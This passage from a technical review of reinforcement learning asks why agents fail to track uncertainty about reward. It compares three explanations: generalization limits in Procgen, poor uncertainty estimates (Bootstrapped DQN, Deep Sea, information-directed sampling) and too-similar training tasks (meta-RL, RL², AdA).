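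Some of LEEP's losses to PPO had little to do with generalization. In StarPilot, LEEP scored 5.3 on its training levels, compared with 29.0 for PPO, so it had not learned the game in the 25 million steps allowed. The original experiments ran for about twice as long, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Zisselman and colleagues also introduced a method called ExpGen. It trains ten memoryless policies to earn reward and one policy with memory to visit as many different states as possible. At test, the agent follows the reward-seeking policies while enough of them agree on an action. When they disagree, it explores for a few steps to try to reach a state where they agree again. The table gives test scores for five of the games. IDAAC trains the network to ignore irrelevant features of the levels.

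| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 37.0 |

A Maze score of 8.3 means the agent solved 83 per cent of new mazes. Deliberate exploration helped more than LEEP's random choices, which fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument well. But in BigFish, ignoring irrelevant features helped far more than exploring. A missing belief is a plausible cause of failure in Maze and Heist, but poor generalization in deep RL often has other causes.

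ExpGen works partly because exploration carries over to new levels better than reward-seeking. For agents trained on 200 mazes, the gap between training and test performance was 1.7 per cent for exploration and 38.8 per cent for reward-seeking. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent can memorize the route to a particular reward more easily than a strategy for exploring the whole level. ExpGen still falls far short of maintaining a full belief, because its ensemble is frozen and it does not direct its exploration toward resolving the disagreement among its policies.

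In another experiment, they trained a network with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were hidden, so that the agent could find them only by moving around. It solved 85 per cent of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. The researchers had expected this, because an agent with memory can work out from its movements which training maze it is in and then follow the route it has learned. If the network did that, it had a belief of sorts, but one that covered only the 128 training mazes. Training can reward an agent for telling the training tasks apart without rewarding it for considering any others.

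These experiments bear only indirectly on uncertainty over reward. The goal of a Procgen maze is the same in every level, and the agent's mistakes are usually about how to reach it. The theory treats uncertainty about rewards the same way as uncertainty about transitions, but the Procgen results do not show that LEEP or ExpGen would help an agent choose between a coin and the end of a level.

### Beyond games

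The argument has since spread to other kinds of training, including offline RL, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything until it is deployed. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that both rewards and transitions remain uncertain for actions that the data rarely cover. It proposes a policy that adapts to what happens during the test episode, with no lasting change to its parameters.

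*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to language models that learn by RL to solve problems in written steps. These models can read everything they have written, so they have the memory that the DQN agent lacked. The paper proves that if the task is known, some optimal policy goes straight to the answer and never backtracks. If extra steps are penalized at all, backtracking is strictly worse. A model can therefore satisfy the training objective by memorizing the training answers.

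Their illustration is a tree with four equally likely answers at the ends of its branches. A fixed policy that always goes to the same answer succeeds a quarter of the time. A policy that crosses off each wrong answer and tries another always succeeds eventually. This advantage grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, but so does the number of attempts, because the adaptive policy has to try about half the answers on average.

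They also trained models with a method called BARL, which samples several candidate answers to each problem and treats each one as a hypothesis about what will earn reward. It lowers the weight of a hypothesis when the rewards do not match its predictions. On mathematics problems, models trained with BARL did better than models trained with GRPO, a standard RL method, and used up to 50 per cent fewer tokens. BARL also beat a method that rewards progress at each step, so more frequent reward probably does not explain all of the improvement. But the models received no reward during testing and had to judge their own progress, so this is weaker evidence about learning from reward during an episode. Ordinary RL also sometimes produces models that backtrack, which is consistent with the theorem because it shows only that training need not produce this behaviour.

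### Would enough training levels solve the problem?

One objection is that this problem arises only when agents have too little data. Ghosh and colleagues accept that with enough zoos the robot would learn to read maps reliably, and Rahme says the same of a training set that contained every picture of every animal. Once a single policy is optimal in every MDP still possible under the posterior, the epistemic POMDP has the same solution as an ordinary MDP, so standard training is enough.

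Ghosh (2021), in the blog post *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, replies that test error never reaches zero, and that a policy which repeats its mistakes keeps losing reward for each error until the episode ends. The loss can be large even for an accurate agent. In the clothing task with no limit on guesses and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that keeps repeating a wrong label loses 100 in total, while one that guesses uniformly among the ten labels loses about 8.3 on average. An agent that never changes its guess must therefore be right on about 92 per cent of new pictures to match one that ignores the picture.

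More data reduces the loss. At 99 per cent accuracy, the agent that repeats itself loses 1.0 per picture on average, and the agent that uses elimination loses less than 0.09. Whether that difference justifies training a more complicated agent depends on how bad it is to get stuck. It may hardly matter in a short game, but a robot that keeps driving into the same wall needs some way to stop.

The objection also depends on more levels settling the question. The coin was at the end of the level in all of the roughly 100,000 CoinRun levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training, so by Bayes' rule the odds between the two hypotheses after the last level were the same as the prior odds.

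## Second explanation: neural networks give poor estimates of their own uncertainty

If a designer does want an agent to seek out what it doesn't know, the agent needs some measure of what it knows little about, and most deep RL agents have none. DQN and its relatives keep only a single estimate of the return from each action. An estimate of 0.4 may mean that the agent has tried the action a thousand times and earned 0.4 on average, or that it has never tried the action and the network happened to output 0.4. Testing the action would be informative only in the second case, but the estimate is the same in both.

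Ian Osband, Benjamin Van Roy and several co-authors have argued for this explanation since the mid-2010s. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell et al., 2016) criticized the use of a single number to estimate each value and proposed that agents keep a distribution over possible values instead. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) stated that most of the leading deep RL algorithms did not represent uncertainty at all.

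### Random actions in Deep Sea

An agent that cannot tell what it doesn't know usually explores by acting at random some of the time. This can fail badly, as the Deep Sea task shows. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns, and at each step it drops one row and moves left or right. In the 2018 version, each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, moves left carry none, and the only positive reward is 1, for reaching the bottom right corner. An episode lasts N steps, so the agent reaches the corner only if it moves right every time, for a total reward of 0.99. The action that moves the agent right varies from square to square, so the agent can't solve the task by always choosing the same action.

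With 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ possible sequences of moves, so uniformly random actions find the right one about once in a million episodes. An ε-greedy agent can do much worse. It soon learns that moving right is penalised and moving left is not, so it moves right only when it picks that action at random. If it acts at random 10 per cent of the time, it has a 5 per cent chance of moving right at each step and about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of moving right 20 times in a row.

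Until the agent reaches the corner, the rewards it has received are equally consistent with a reward in the corner and with no reward anywhere. But the agent can reach only 210 squares, so if it knew which ones it had never visited, it could work its way towards them in far fewer episodes. Osband and Van Roy call this deep exploration, which means planning several steps ahead to gain information, including steps that bring no reward or information by themselves.

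### Drawing one hypothesis and sticking to it

Posterior sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, uses an agent's belief to direct exploration. The agent draws one hypothesis from its belief, acts as if that hypothesis were true, updates the belief, and draws again. It therefore tries each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best. This means it sometimes tries actions that might be best but never tries ones it knows to be bad.

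Sampling a whole task and then solving it is too slow for large problems. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) instead proposes sampling the value estimates directly. If an action's value is very uncertain, some samples will be high, and the agent will try the action when it draws one of them.

Bootstrapped DQN does this with a neural network. It splits the upper part of the network into several heads, each of which gives a complete set of value estimates. Each head can train on its own random share of the agent's experience. This follows the bootstrap, a statistical method that re-estimates a quantity on random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows it until the episode ends.

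The agent has to keep the same head for the whole episode to reach the corner of Deep Sea reliably. Suppose half of the heads overestimate the unvisited corner and always move right, and the other half always move left. An agent that picks one head per episode reaches the corner in half of its episodes on average. An agent that picks a new head at every step moves right half the time, so it again reaches the corner about once in 1,048,576 episodes. Osband and colleagues saw this pattern on a simpler task, a chain of states with the large reward at the far end. Bootstrapped DQN solved long chains, but versions that picked a new head at every step or combined the heads into one policy did not.

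On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30 per cent faster than DQN on average, but its best scores were roughly the same. The researchers point out that in many of these games, there are always small rewards on the way to the best policy, so random exploration already works fairly well.

### Agreement without evidence

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its members' predictions differ, but those predictions may not differ where data are missing. If every reward so far has been zero, each member can fit the data by predicting zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. If they all do, the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is zero in those states, even though the agent has no data from them.

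Bootstrapped DQN had little protection against this. In the Atari experiments, all the heads trained on the same data, because giving each head a different share had little effect. The heads disagreed because they started with different random weights and each trained towards its own estimates. Osband and colleagues warned that these sources of disagreement would not be enough in every task.

The 2018 paper adds a randomized prior function to each member of the ensemble. Member k now estimates the value of action a in state s as

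Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + p_k(s, a)

where p_k is a network with random weights that never change, and f_k is a network that learns. Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the data. Suppose the true value in a familiar state is 0, and the random parts of two members give 0.3 and −0.2 there. Their trained parts learn to output −0.3 and 0.2, and the members agree. In a state that the agent has never visited, no data push the trained parts to cancel the random ones, so the two sums will usually differ. If one member happens to give the corner of Deep Sea a high value, the agent will head there when it draws that member.

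For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Deep networks have no such guarantee, so the evidence that it works for them is experimental. Osband and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 networks on Deep Sea grids with 5 to 60 rows, for up to 500,000 episodes and with five runs each. All the ensembles beat ε-greedy exploration, but only those with prior functions solved the large grids. Their learning time grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows, so going from 20 rows to 40 would multiply it by about eight. With uniformly random actions, the same change increases the expected wait for the reward from about a million episodes to about a trillion.

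Another version pulled each network's weights towards their random starting values. This method is also exact for linear models, but it didn't scale to large grids. The researchers suggest that constraining the weights of a big network may have little effect on its outputs.

In a second test, the agent had to swing a pole upright by moving a cart. The agent lost reward for moving the cart and gained it only while the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre. The ensemble with prior functions was the only method tested that ever achieved a positive return. These results show that a good estimate of uncertainty can determine whether an agent learns anything, but the researchers chose both tasks to be very hard without one, so the results don't show how often this matters in other tasks.

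It is also unclear how much prior functions would help with a problem like CoinRun. Random priors would make an ensemble's predictions differ on a level with the coin in the middle, but not specifically about whether the coin or the end of the level gives the reward. The networks' shared bias toward simple features could still lead most members to run past the coin. The same could happen with LEEP's policies, which have no random priors.

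### Other estimates that go wrong

Some popular ways to estimate uncertainty fail for more basic reasons. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and some researchers leave it on afterwards and treat the variation in the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. But Osband and colleagues prove that copying the whole dataset a thousand times does not change the best-fitting dropout distribution, so an agent that relies on dropout gets the same uncertainty estimate from one observation as from a thousand identical ones.

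Agents can also fail to carry uncertainty from later states back to earlier ones. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 with no reward in between, and the agent is unsure of the value of state 2. It should be equally unsure of the value of state 1. However, many Bayesian methods train the estimate for state 1 by minimizing its squared difference from an independent sample of the estimate for state 2. This error is smallest when the estimate for state 1 is the average of the estimates for state 2, with no uncertainty. In Deep Sea, such an agent could be very unsure about the corner and still have no incentive to head towards it. In Bootstrapped DQN, each head learns the value of state 1 from its own estimate for state 2, so the heads' disagreement about state 2 carries back to state 1.

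### Epistemic neural networks

Large ensembles require a lot of compute. An epistemic neural network is a more general design that takes an extra input z, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Holding z constant gives one consistent hypothesis about everything the network predicts, and varying z shows how far the hypotheses differ. An ensemble is the special case in which z is the index of the ensemble member. Another version, the epinet, attaches a small network that takes as input z and the features the main network has already computed. This gives the agent many hypotheses for little more compute than a single network requires.

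These designs are meant to produce good joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together. Suppose one agent has a coin it knows is fair, and another has a coin it knows is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both agents give heads a 50 per cent chance on the next flip. But the first agent gives two heads in a row a 25 per cent chance, while the second gives it 50 per cent. Only the joint predictions show that the second agent could find out which kind of coin it has from one flip, while the first has nothing to learn about its coin.

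### Bayesian ensembles in 2026

In *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Vaart (2026) asks whether ensembles would explore better if they were closer to a true Bayesian posterior. His method, SMC-DQN, keeps a population of networks and gives more weight to those that fit new data better. It then resamples the population by weight and adjusts each network with further noisy training steps.

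He tested SMC-DQN on bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks that includes Deep Sea, using ensembles of ten. On a 30-by-30 Deep Sea grid, where random actions would need about a billion episodes, SMC-DQN learned within 10,000 and did about as well as Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions. The ensemble's disagreement stayed high in squares the agent had not visited, as it should. SMC-DQN did much better at swinging up a pole, where Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions failed with an ensemble of ten. It also beat an ensemble without prior functions on all four tasks, but its updates take much longer to compute.

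Approximating the posterior more carefully sometimes helps a lot and sometimes hardly at all, possibly because the posterior rests on false assumptions. Bayesian value learning usually assumes that errors in the value estimates follow a Gaussian distribution, and this assumption failed van der Vaart's statistical tests on every benchmark. When the assumption is false, even a perfect approximation of the posterior gives the wrong uncertainty. Van der Vaart improved performance by changing the prior over the network's weights, and improved it further with a prior learned from other tasks. He also notes that few practitioners use the more elaborate Bayesian methods, because these often fail to beat simple ensembles and are harder to tune.

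### The spread of returns

Distributional RL trains a network to predict the whole distribution of returns that an action might bring, where DQN predicts only the average. This distribution measures how much the returns vary, not how uncertain the agent is about its own estimates. Osband and colleagues use a coin to show the difference. Suppose heads pays 1, tails pays 0, and the agent has seen 500 of each. A distributional agent correctly predicts that the two payoffs are equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. If the agent started out treating every probability of heads as equally likely, its uncertainty about that probability now has a standard deviation of only 0.016.

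An agent that explored wherever the predicted returns were most spread out would keep flipping this coin. It might also neglect an action it had tried only once, since a single result has no spread for the network to learn. Distributional RL has improved scores on standard benchmarks, but these gains are not evidence that an agent can recognize what it has yet to learn. D4PG, a strong algorithm that uses distributional RL, never earned a positive return in the pole task.

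### New states and new evidence

Novelty bonuses, the extra rewards for visiting unfamiliar states, work well when new states tend to contain the missing information. But a new state may contain no evidence about reward, and a familiar state may contain some. The racing car that has always found the finish line under a red banner would get as large a bonus for unfamiliar scenery as for the one track where the line and the banner are in different places, even though only that track could show which of the two is rewarded.

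A state's value can also be clear before the agent has visited it. If reward depends on a few features in a simple way, observations of other states may be enough to determine that value. In Deep Sea, methods that computed their optimism from exact visit counts scaled much worse than the ensemble with prior functions. At worst, a novelty bonus attracts the agent to a source of random noise, which keeps producing new observations.

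Some methods instead reward information gain, the expected improvement in the agent's own model. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), agents with this reward explored more thoroughly than agents with a novelty bonus, both in a simple tabular version and with DreamerV3, a deep RL algorithm that learns a model of its environment. However, the information gained was about how states change, so an agent could learn all of it and still not know which states give reward.

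AIhub's *exploring exploration* (2020) adds that designers mostly use such bonuses to give an agent varied experience during training. These bonuses do little to help a trained agent investigate an unfamiliar situation when it has to make a decision.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared agents with people in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They had 24 adults and 26 children play for up to 20 minutes each and told them nothing about goals or scores. They trained two kinds of agent for a million steps on exploration rewards alone. One was rewarded for reaching the boundary of familiar territory, the other for visiting varied states. Adults did better than both on all five measures of exploration, and the agents needed over 100 times as many interactions to reach similar performance. Part of the gap must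 come from prior knowledge, since most participants had played video games and about half of the adults had played Minecraft.

In this experiment, the measure of information gain depended only on how often a player had tried each action in each state, so a player could score highly by trying actions that did nothing. Lidayan and colleagues at first found no significant correlation between this measure and how much people achieved. In the journal version, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (2026), the correlation is positive for both adults and children, but for children it is weaker than the correlations for the variety of states visited and for the player's influence over the environment. The study gives good evidence that agents using current exploration rewards fall well short of human exploration, but little evidence about uncertainty over reward, because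 the players had no reward to work out.

### What posterior sampling leaves out

Posterior sampling accounts for the agent's uncertainty but ignores the value of reducing it. In the safe/risky example, where the risky action has a 0.4 chance of being good, an agent that samples anew at each step chooses the risky action with probability 0.4 until it has tried it once. If the action is good, the agent takes the safe action about 1.5 times on average before finding out. Averaged over the good and bad cases, it earns about 6.4 over ten steps, compared with 6.7 for the Bayes-optimal agent. If it still hasn't tried the risky action by the last step, it does so with probability 0.4, even though it can no longer use what it learns.

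Sticking to one sample for the whole episode, which was essential in Deep Sea, is harmful here. If the agent draws "the risky action is good" and follows it for all ten steps whatever happens, its expected return is 4.0. Otherwise it plays safe and earns 5.0. The average is 4.6, less than the 5.0 it would earn by never exploring. Bootstrapped DQN can accept this loss in training because it has thousands of later episodes in which to use what it learned, but an agent that meets a task only once has no later episodes in which to recover the loss.

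The loss can be much larger when the informative action is never the best one. Suppose there are 16 doors, one of which gives a reward of 1 every time while the others give nothing, and a sign shows which door it is. Reading the sign gives no reward. Under every hypothesis about which door is right, the best action is to open that door, so posterior sampling never reads the sign. It opens an average of 7.5 wrong doors before finding the right one, whereas reading the sign would take a single step.

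### Information-directed sampling

Lu and colleagues treat information as a means to reward, with a cost that the agent should weigh against the benefit. Information-directed sampling turns this into a rule. For each action a, the agent computes the expected shortfall Δ(a), which is how much less reward it expects from a than it would earn by taking the best action with full knowledge of the task. It also computes I(a), the number of bits of information it expects to gain about which action is best. It then chooses the action with the lowest value of

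Δ(a)² / I(a)

Strictly, the agent looks for the probabilities of choosing each action that give the lowest ratio, but in both examples below the best choice is a single action.

In the 16-door example, reading the sign has a shortfall of 1 and provides 4 bits, for a ratio of 0.25. Opening a door has a shortfall of 15/16 but provides only about 0.34 bits, for a ratio of 2.6, so the agent reads the sign. In the safe/risky example, playing safe provides no information, so its ratio is infinite. The risky action has a shortfall of 0.3 and provides 0.97 bits, for a ratio of 0.09, so the agent tries it at once and earns the full 6.7.

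Because I(a) counts only information about which action is best, random noise and new scenery do not increase it. This corrects the main faults of novelty bonuses and posterior sampling. But the basic rule ignores how many steps remain, so the agent would still try the risky action with one step left, when the safe action is better. In large tasks, the agent also has to estimate I(a) from its own joint predictions. If the members of an ensemble make the same wrong prediction about an unvisited state, the estimated information there is close to zero, and the rule gives the agent no reason to visit it.

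## Third explanation: the training tasks were too alike

If the reward function never changes during training, as in CoinRun, an agent gains nothing from forming beliefs about it, however well it estimates its own uncertainty. According to the third explanation, agents would learn to track uncertainty over reward if the reward function varied between tasks and they had to work out each time which one applied.

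To train an agent to find out which goal is rewarded, a designer could reward getting the coin in some levels and reaching the end in others, with nothing on the screen to show which. The agent would then play each level several times. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels instead taught the agent that the coin is the goal.

Training of this kind is called meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL). The agent trains on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one while interacting with it. Duan, Schulman and colleagues published a memory-based version in *RL²* in November 2016, as did Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues in *Learning to reinforcement learn* the same month.

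### Slow learning and fast learning

RL² works as follows.

1. The training program draws a task at random. The rewards, the transitions or both differ from task to task, and the agent does not know which task it has.
2. The agent plays several episodes of the task. Its policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next and so has a memory. At each step the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a signal that shows whether an episode has just ended.
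3. At the end of an episode the task starts again, but the network keeps its memory. The program erases the memory only when it draws a new task.
4. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total return over all the episodes of a task.

The weights change slowly during training, over many tasks. They then stay fixed, and the agent learns each new task only through changes in its memory. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same procedure, with one episode per task that was long enough for the agent to learn something and use it.

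Because step 4 counts the total over all episodes, the agent can afford a poor first episode if what it learns improves the later ones. The reward input in step 2 matters just as much. When Wang and colleagues removed it, their agents performed at chance on every bandit task. (In a bandit task, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose payoffs it does not know.)

### Why the best policy is Bayes-optimal

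Let ρ(M) be the probability that the training program draws task M, and let J_M(π) be the total return that policy π can expect in M. Meta-RL looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = Σ ρ(M) J_M(π)

This objective is the expected return under the prior ρ, so a policy that maximizes it is Bayes-optimal by definition. The epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues has the same objective, but here the designer chooses the distribution and can draw as many tasks from it as training needs.

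*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that a network can learn to apply Bayes' rule without being programmed to, because the training data already contain the result. Suppose there are 1,000 training tasks with a button, which gives a reward 80 per cent of the time in 400 good tasks and 20 per cent of the time in 600 bad ones. If the agent presses the button once in each task, it gets a reward in about 320 of the good tasks and 120 of the bad ones. Good tasks therefore make up about 73 per cent of the roughly 440 tasks where the first press gave a reward, which matches the probability given by Bayes' rule.

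A network that has to predict the second press does best if it gives a 64 per cent chance of reward after a first press that paid (0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2). To do so, it must remember whether the first press paid. With longer histories, the share of tasks of type M among those that produced history h is

P(M | h) ∝ ρ(M) × the probability of the observed rewards and states in M, given the actions taken

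The agent's own action probabilities cancel out, because the agent chose its actions based on the history, without knowing M. The action with the highest average return after h is therefore the one a Bayesian agent with prior ρ would choose.

The memory does not have to store the whole history if only the counts matter, as with coin flips. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict coin flips and found that its internal states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

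The result depends on the training signal. Ortega and colleagues also describe agents that learn posterior sampling by copying experts who know which task they are in. In the 16-door example, experts who know the right door don't need the sign, so an agent that copies them never learns to read it. Only training on the agent's own return gives it a reason to give up immediate reward for information.

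Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the best policy. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states that the network must be able to represent the Bayes-optimal policy and that the training algorithm must find the global optimum.

### How close the first agents came

Duan and colleagues tested both conditions on bandits where each arm gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared RL² with the Gittins index, a rule that is Bayes-optimal if play continues forever and future rewards are discounted. The table shows average total reward.

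| Task | Random | Posterior sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can slightly beat the Gittins index on the short tasks because it trained for exactly the number of pulls those tasks allow. On the largest task, it did worse than the index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins policy. It then matched the index, which showed that the network could represent a better policy than the one RL had found.

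Wang and colleagues built a bandit in which the agent has to give up reward for information. One of ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount shows which arm pays 5. The agent has five pulls. If it tries the ten ordinary arms one by one until it finds the best, it earns 11.0 on average. If it pulls the eleventh arm first, it earns about 0.55 on that pull and 5 on each of the other four, or 20.55 in total. The agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first. Posterior sampling never pulls that arm, just as it never reads the sign in the 16-door example.

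In another experiment, modelled on a 1949 study of monkeys, the agent saw two photographs and chose one by turning towards it. One photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1. The pair stayed the same for up to ten rounds, but the photographs could swap sides. The best type of agent chose correctly from the second round on, even with photographs that had never appeared in training. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to form reward hypotheses about unfamiliar objects and rule one out after a single reward.

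### Comparing networks with exact Bayesian agents

A fixed rule can also score well, so *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared the behavior and memory of trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions. The study trained ten networks on each of ten prediction tasks, such as predicting flips of a coin with unknown bias, and four two-armed bandit tasks. Each task lasted 20 steps.

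On prediction tasks, they gave the trained networks and the Bayesian agents the same observations and measured how much their predicted probabilities differed. On bandit tasks, they compared expected reward instead, because several policies can be equally good. The two kinds of agent were almost indistinguishable on both measures. Networks that had no recurrent memory and saw only the last few steps did much worse.

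To compare the internal states, the researchers trained a separate network to translate one agent's state into the other's after the same history. They then checked whether the second agent, starting from the translated state, gave the same output as the first. Translating from the trained agent to the Bayesian agent worked very well. The trained agent's state contained what the Bayesian agent needed, and the outputs matched. The reverse translation was sometimes less accurate, probably because the trained agent stores some differences that don't matter, such as the order of heads and tails, which a Bayesian agent's counts leave out.

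The match between states is weak evidence by itself, because the states of untrained networks could often be translated about as well. A random recurrent network tends to map each history to a different state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from that state. The stronger evidence is that the outputs of trained networks depended on this information as a Bayesian agent's would.

Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks with known exact solutions, and these tasks are very simple. For a bandit whose two arms give a reward of 1 or 0, a Bayesian agent needs only four numbers, the counts of successes and failures for each arm. Even so, training on the bandits took 100 million steps. The experiment shows that ordinary deep RL can produce a belief about reward when the tasks require one, which is strong evidence against the idea that neural networks are unable to have one. The researchers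 leave open whether training would also find the Bayes-optimal policy in a complex game.

### The training distribution becomes the prior

A meta-trained agent is, at best, Bayes-optimal for the distribution it trained on. In the safe/risky example with ten steps, if the risky action is good in only 5 per cent of training tasks, the agent learns never to try it. In a new setting where the risky action is usually good, the agent would keep choosing the safe action because its weights no longer change.

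Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong prior. They trained some agents on two-armed bandits in which the arms' reward probabilities always added up to 1. In one version, one arm gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. After a single loss on the first arm, an agent trained on this version should expect the second arm to give a reward with probability 0.82. If the arms are independent, with probabilities drawn uniformly, the loss provides no information about the second arm, and its expected reward is 0.5. Agents trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than agents trained on independent ones. The linked-arm prior assigned zero probability to both arms being bad, and under Bayes' rule no evidence could raise it.

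Agents trained with chances of 90 and 10 per cent, or 75 and 25, also did well when the two chances could be any pair that added up to 100 per cent. Agents trained only on 60 and 40 generalized poorly. The theory does not predict whether a network will generalize well to histories that never occurred in training, and simplicity bias could again favour the wrong hypothesis.

The kind of variety also matters. Duan and colleagues note that the agent must use a belief about which task it faces only if different tasks call for different strategies. If the risky action gives a reward of 0.2 in some tasks and 0.4 in others, the safe action is best in all of them, so the agent has nothing to find out. If the first image shows which kind of task it is, the agent can react to the image without testing anything. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) examines what kind of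 variety is needed when tasks differ in their transitions. Shah and colleagues' coloured-sphere task also varied, but under the third explanation, the agent would have learned to use the penalties only if some partners in training had been wrong.

### When exploration never gets started

An agent also has to discover during training that exploration leads to more reward, and it can fail to do so even if the task distribution is ideal. Exploration increases reward only if the agent can use the information it finds, and the agent can learn to use information only if it sometimes finds some.

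In the bandit with eleven arms, an agent that has not yet learned what the eleventh arm's payoff means loses reward by pulling it. If it pulls that arm first and then chooses at random among the other ten, it earns 6.15 on average, compared with 7.0 if it chooses at random among the ten from the start. Training therefore discourages the first step of the best strategy until the agent has learned the second. Wang and colleagues' agent learned both steps anyway, probably because an entropy bonus made it choose almost at random early in training, so it pulled the eleventh arm often enough to learn what the payoff meant. They also gave the agent its last reward in a form that was easy to read.

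Random behaviour helps much less in a large task. If the agent uncovers the useful information by chance in one task in a thousand, and then happens to use it correctly one time in a thousand, it sees the benefit in only one task in a million.

Results from the first agents suggest that this is a practical problem. Duan and colleagues trained RL² in small 3D mazes, where it had two episodes to find a target that stayed in the same place. In its best run, the agent found the target in about 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, averaged over the successful episodes in new mazes. But the results varied greatly with the network's random starting weights, and even the best agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. In the photograph task, only 43 per cent of training runs reached top performance with the best settings and the better of two network designs,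 compared with 26 per cent with the other design.

Later methods such as VariBAD, HyperX and DREAM add separate training signals for identifying or exploring the task. Another approach is to keep the basic method and change the training tasks.

### The Adaptive Agent

The Adaptive Agents Team (2023) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried this on a very large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In each task, rules determine what happens when certain objects come close together. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube. Some or all of the rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. In training, AdA had between one and six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each to learn a task, and it kept its memory between them.

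The main version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn much from, so the team used a curriculum, which automatically selects suitable ones. One curriculum kept a task only if the scores of AdA and a policy that did nothing met certain conditions. Another kept an archive of the tasks where AdA seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible return. Both moved from simpler to harder tasks as the agent improved, and both gave much better results than random selection. For its first 4 billion steps, AdA also learned partly from a smaller agent the team had already trained.

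AdA scored higher in the last episode when it was given more episodes on over 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players. In one of these, it tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. This looks like testing hypotheses, but nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for such a world, so the team could not repeat Mikulik and colleagues' comparison.

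AdA is the best evidence here that more varied tasks and curricula can overcome the difficulty of learning to explore. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than training on 200 million, especially for the larger of two networks, which suggests that even 200 million tasks were few enough for a large network to overfit. The training distribution still limited AdA, which failed a task that people could solve by using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world.

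A curriculum that chooses tasks by the agent's performance also changes the prior that the agent learns. Ortega and colleagues suggest doing this deliberately to make agents more or less cautious. If a curriculum raised the share of risky actions that are good from 40 to 80 per cent, the agent would learn to try the risky action even with one step left, when it should play safe. AdA's good results on tasks from the original distribution suggest that any distortion of its prior was not serious.

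AdA always received a description of its goal, which is the main limitation of its results as evidence about uncertainty over reward. It had to find out which actions would achieve the goal, while an agent in CoinRun would have to find out what the goal was. The theory covers both problems, but AdA's results are direct evidence only about finding out how to achieve a known goal.

### In-context reinforcement learning in 2026

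Researchers now often call this kind of learning in-context RL, because the agent adapts using its memory while its weights stay fixed. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have largely replaced the simpler recurrent networks of 2016. In AdA's world, a plain recurrent network adapted much worse than a transformer.

Some newer work relaxes the original method's assumptions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys tasks that change while the agent is learning them. Wang and colleagues studied a small version of this in 2016, using a bandit whose payoffs shifted slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. Their agent learned to give recent rewards more weight when the shifts were quick. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safety constraints with a method that trains a network to imitate the learning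 histories of another RL algorithm. Imitation avoids the problem of getting exploration started, but the agent may explore no better than the algorithm it copies.

Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large general-purpose models increasingly show abilities that once required specially designed meta-training. They add that it is hard to tell whether these abilities are meta-learning without precise definitions and measures.

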